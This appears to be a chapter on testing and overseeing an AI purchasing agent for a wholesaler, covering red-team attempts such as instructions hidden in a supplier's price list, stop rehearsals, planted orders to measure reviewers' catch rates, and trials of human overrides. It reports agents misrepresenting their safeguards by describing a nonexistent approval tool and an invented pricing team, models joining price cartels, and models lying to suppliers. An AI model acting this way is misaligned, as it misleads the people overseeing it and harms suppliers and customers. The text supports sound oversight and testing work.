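The newsroom trial of Project Vend exposed weaknesses that remained after the developers' own tests. A wholesaler can invite its staff to look for weaknesses in a copy of its ordering system that can't contact suppliers. They might forge a promotion, hide instructions in a supplier's price list, ask for new bank details, or split one large purchase into ten.

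If the agent refuses a forged request, the limits behind it have not been tested. Testers should therefore also submit the bad order directly to the purchasing system, as if the agent had been fooled. They should write down beforehand which safeguard ought to stop each attempt.

The only reliable way to check an approval step is to send an order that needs approval and see whether it stops. Asking the agent about its safeguards proves nothing, because it may describe ones that don't exist. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. One, based on GPT-5, claimed to use a tool that filled an Amazon cart and then waited for a person to click the final button, but there was no such tool. Another invented a four-person pricing team and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. These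 models are now old, but newer agents still need the same test.

People in those offices tried to fool the agents several times a day, which Andon Labs concedes makes the setting less realistic. An agent that receives a forged promotion every morning might start to distrust real ones, which is another reason to test on a copy.

### Rehearsing a stop

A rehearsal should begin with a fault that the people on duty don't expect. A technician multiplies the copy's spending by ten and starts a timer. The breaker should trip after about 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If it takes 15 minutes, the spending records probably reach it too late.

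Staff should time how long it takes for somebody to answer the phone and for reviewers then to sort 139 test orders into those to keep and those to cancel. The reviewers have less than two hours. Staff should also check that the agent's emails have stopped, that cancellations still go out, and that the fallback rule produces sensible orders.

A test copy can have connections that the live system lacks, so the wholesaler should also stop the live agent once, during a quiet hour, to confirm that no orders go out, and then practise restarting it.

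### Planting wrong orders for reviewers

To measure the catch rate, the wholesaler mixes invented wrong orders with the real ones that reviewers see. The purchasing system keeps a hidden list of the invented orders and discards them after the reviewer's decision. Each also carries a nonexistent supplier address, so it can't reach a supplier if the system fails to discard it. The system must also exclude these orders from its count of stock on order. If 280 invented cases of yogurt stayed in the records, the formula would order no yogurt for almost two weeks.

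Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not which orders are tests. Telling them the answer afterwards gives them feedback they rarely get from real orders.

Suppose the reviewers stop 36 of 60 planted orders. The catch rate is 60%, but luck affects any sample. For a catch rate c measured on n orders, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/60) ≈ 0.12

The true rate is therefore probably between 48% and 72%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tests. Sixty tests are enough for some decisions, because reviewing the 50 flagged orders saves more than it costs at any catch rate above 8%. They are too few to compare two reviewers: if one stops 18 of 30 and the other 21 of 30, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of 24 points.

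The total can also hide a type of error that reviewers consistently miss. To reach 36, they might have caught all 20 orders to a wrong supplier, 16 of the 20 with ten times the right quantity, and none of the 20 with a small overcharge. More training might help with the quantities, but software should check the prices.

When reviewers catch every wrong order in the test, the formula above gives a margin of zero, so a different calculation is needed. If reviewers miss a share p of wrong orders, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. The *rule of three* therefore says that after n tests with no misses, the true miss rate is probably no higher than 3/n. Sixty tests without a miss still allow a miss rate of 5%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 tests without a miss.

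The rule holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the errors that will occur. Sending the same oversized order to a software limit 300 times shows only that the limit stops that order. The rule also doesn't cover a fraudster who invents a new trick.

Planting too many wrong orders distorts the result, because people find errors more easily when errors are common. With one planted order a day, 60 tests take 12 weeks, and the share of wrong orders on the reviewer's list rises from 6% to about 8%. With six a day, the tests would take only two weeks, but the share would rise to 16%, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

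### Finding out whether overrides help

Counting overrides doesn't show whether they are any good. A low count can mean that the agent orders well or that nobody is reading.

Comparing the orders that people changed with the rest can mislead, because people may have stepped in where shortages were already likely. If 15% of a wholesaler's products with changed orders run out of stock, compared with 5% of the rest, the changes may not have caused the difference. The wholesaler needs to know what would have happened to the same kind of product without the change.

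A company can test whether people's overrides help by ignoring some of them at random, as a car-parts retailer did in some of its stores. Suppose people want to change orders for 1,000 products in a month. The software makes the changes for 500 of them, chosen at random, and sends its own orders for the other 500. If 15% of the first group run out and 25% of the second group do, the overrides reduced the share of products that ran out by about 10 percentage points, give or take five.

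Comparing profit takes a larger trial than comparing shortages because profit varies more. If monthly profit per product has a standard deviation of $150, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 500 products is about $19. Reducing it to $10 takes about 1,700 products in each group. The wholesaler should still compare both profit and shortages, because overrides that prevent shortages by filling the warehouse may lose money.

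The random draw that decides whether the software applies a manager's changes to a product's orders should hold for several weeks. If there were a new draw for every order, a manager whose reduction the software did not apply on Monday could cut the order by twice as much on Tuesday. Substitutes, such as two brands of yogurt, should be in the same group because customers who find one missing may buy the other.

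If staff expect the software to ignore their changes to a product, they may stop proposing them. A fair comparison therefore includes all the products in each group, whether or not anybody tried to change them. Zhao and colleagues randomized workers instead of products, which also captures how people behave under a new rule.

Plain errors, such as duplicate orders, stay outside the trial, and reviewers can always stop them.

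### What to watch after launch

| Measure | Wholesaler's normal level | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | About 96% of flagged orders | A sudden fall suggests a fault in the agent; a slow rise suggests that reviewers have stopped reading |
| Time per review | 3 minutes | Much shorter reviews suggest clicking through; longer ones suggest that the screen lacks a fact |
| Catch rate on planted orders | 60% | A fall suggests fatigue or a kind of error that the screen hides |
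| False holds | 1% of good orders reviewed | A rise suggests tight limits or fearful reviewers |
| Expired reviews | Almost none | A rise means too many flags or too few reviewers |
| Breaker trips | Almost none | A trip suggests a fault, or a trip level that is too low for a growing business |

Several of these measures can only be interpreted together. If review time falls while the catch rate holds steady, the reviewers have learned the job, but if the catch rate falls too, they are probably tired. If the automatic stop hasn't triggered in a year, the agent may be working well or the stop may be broken, and only a rehearsal can show which.

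None of the six shows whether the agent buys well, so the wholesaler also needs to track waste, shortages and profit. In *AutoVend*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other model, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time.

### When to give the agent more or less authority

Under the review rule, checking an order costs more than it saves when the order's chance of being wrong is below 0.83%, or one in 120. By the rule of three, the wholesaler can conclude with about 95% confidence that a category is below that level if an audit of 3 × 120 = 360 randomly chosen orders finds no errors. This assumes that the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only 60% of them would need to check 600 orders and find no errors.

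The numbers have to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a manager who checks the tally every day will eventually see a lucky streak and may widen the agent's authority because of it.

| If this happens | Then | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 360 audited orders in a category contain no error | Stop reviewing its ordinary orders, but keep auditing a sample | Statistics, applied to the wholesaler's own estimates of costs |
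| A random trial shows that overrides lower profit on some products | Stop people changing those quantities | Experiment |
| The limits stop every test order and a rehearsed stop succeeds | Raise one category's spending cap by up to half | Judgment |
| The catch rate falls from 36 of 60 to 18 of 60 | Lower the caps and give each reviewer fewer orders | Statistics for the fall, judgment for the response |
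| The agent gets a new model or new instructions | Return to a parallel run for at least two weeks | Evidence that models differ, judgment for the length |
| An order passes a limit that should have held it | Stop the agent until somebody finds the cause | Judgment, supported by Knight's losses |

A replacement model needs its own tests even if the old model placed orders without problems, because a newer model can be better in one respect and worse in another. In a version of Vending-Bench where agents compete, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 never did, but it still lied to suppliers and earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player test. GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

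Reducing the agent's authority should require less evidence than extending it. Reviewing a safe category for a month longer than necessary wastes $2 an order, but a faulty limit can cost the wholesaler hundreds of thousands of dollars in an hour. Any reviewer should be able to narrow the agent's authority immediately, and the person who widens it should not be someone whose budget benefits from fewer reviews.
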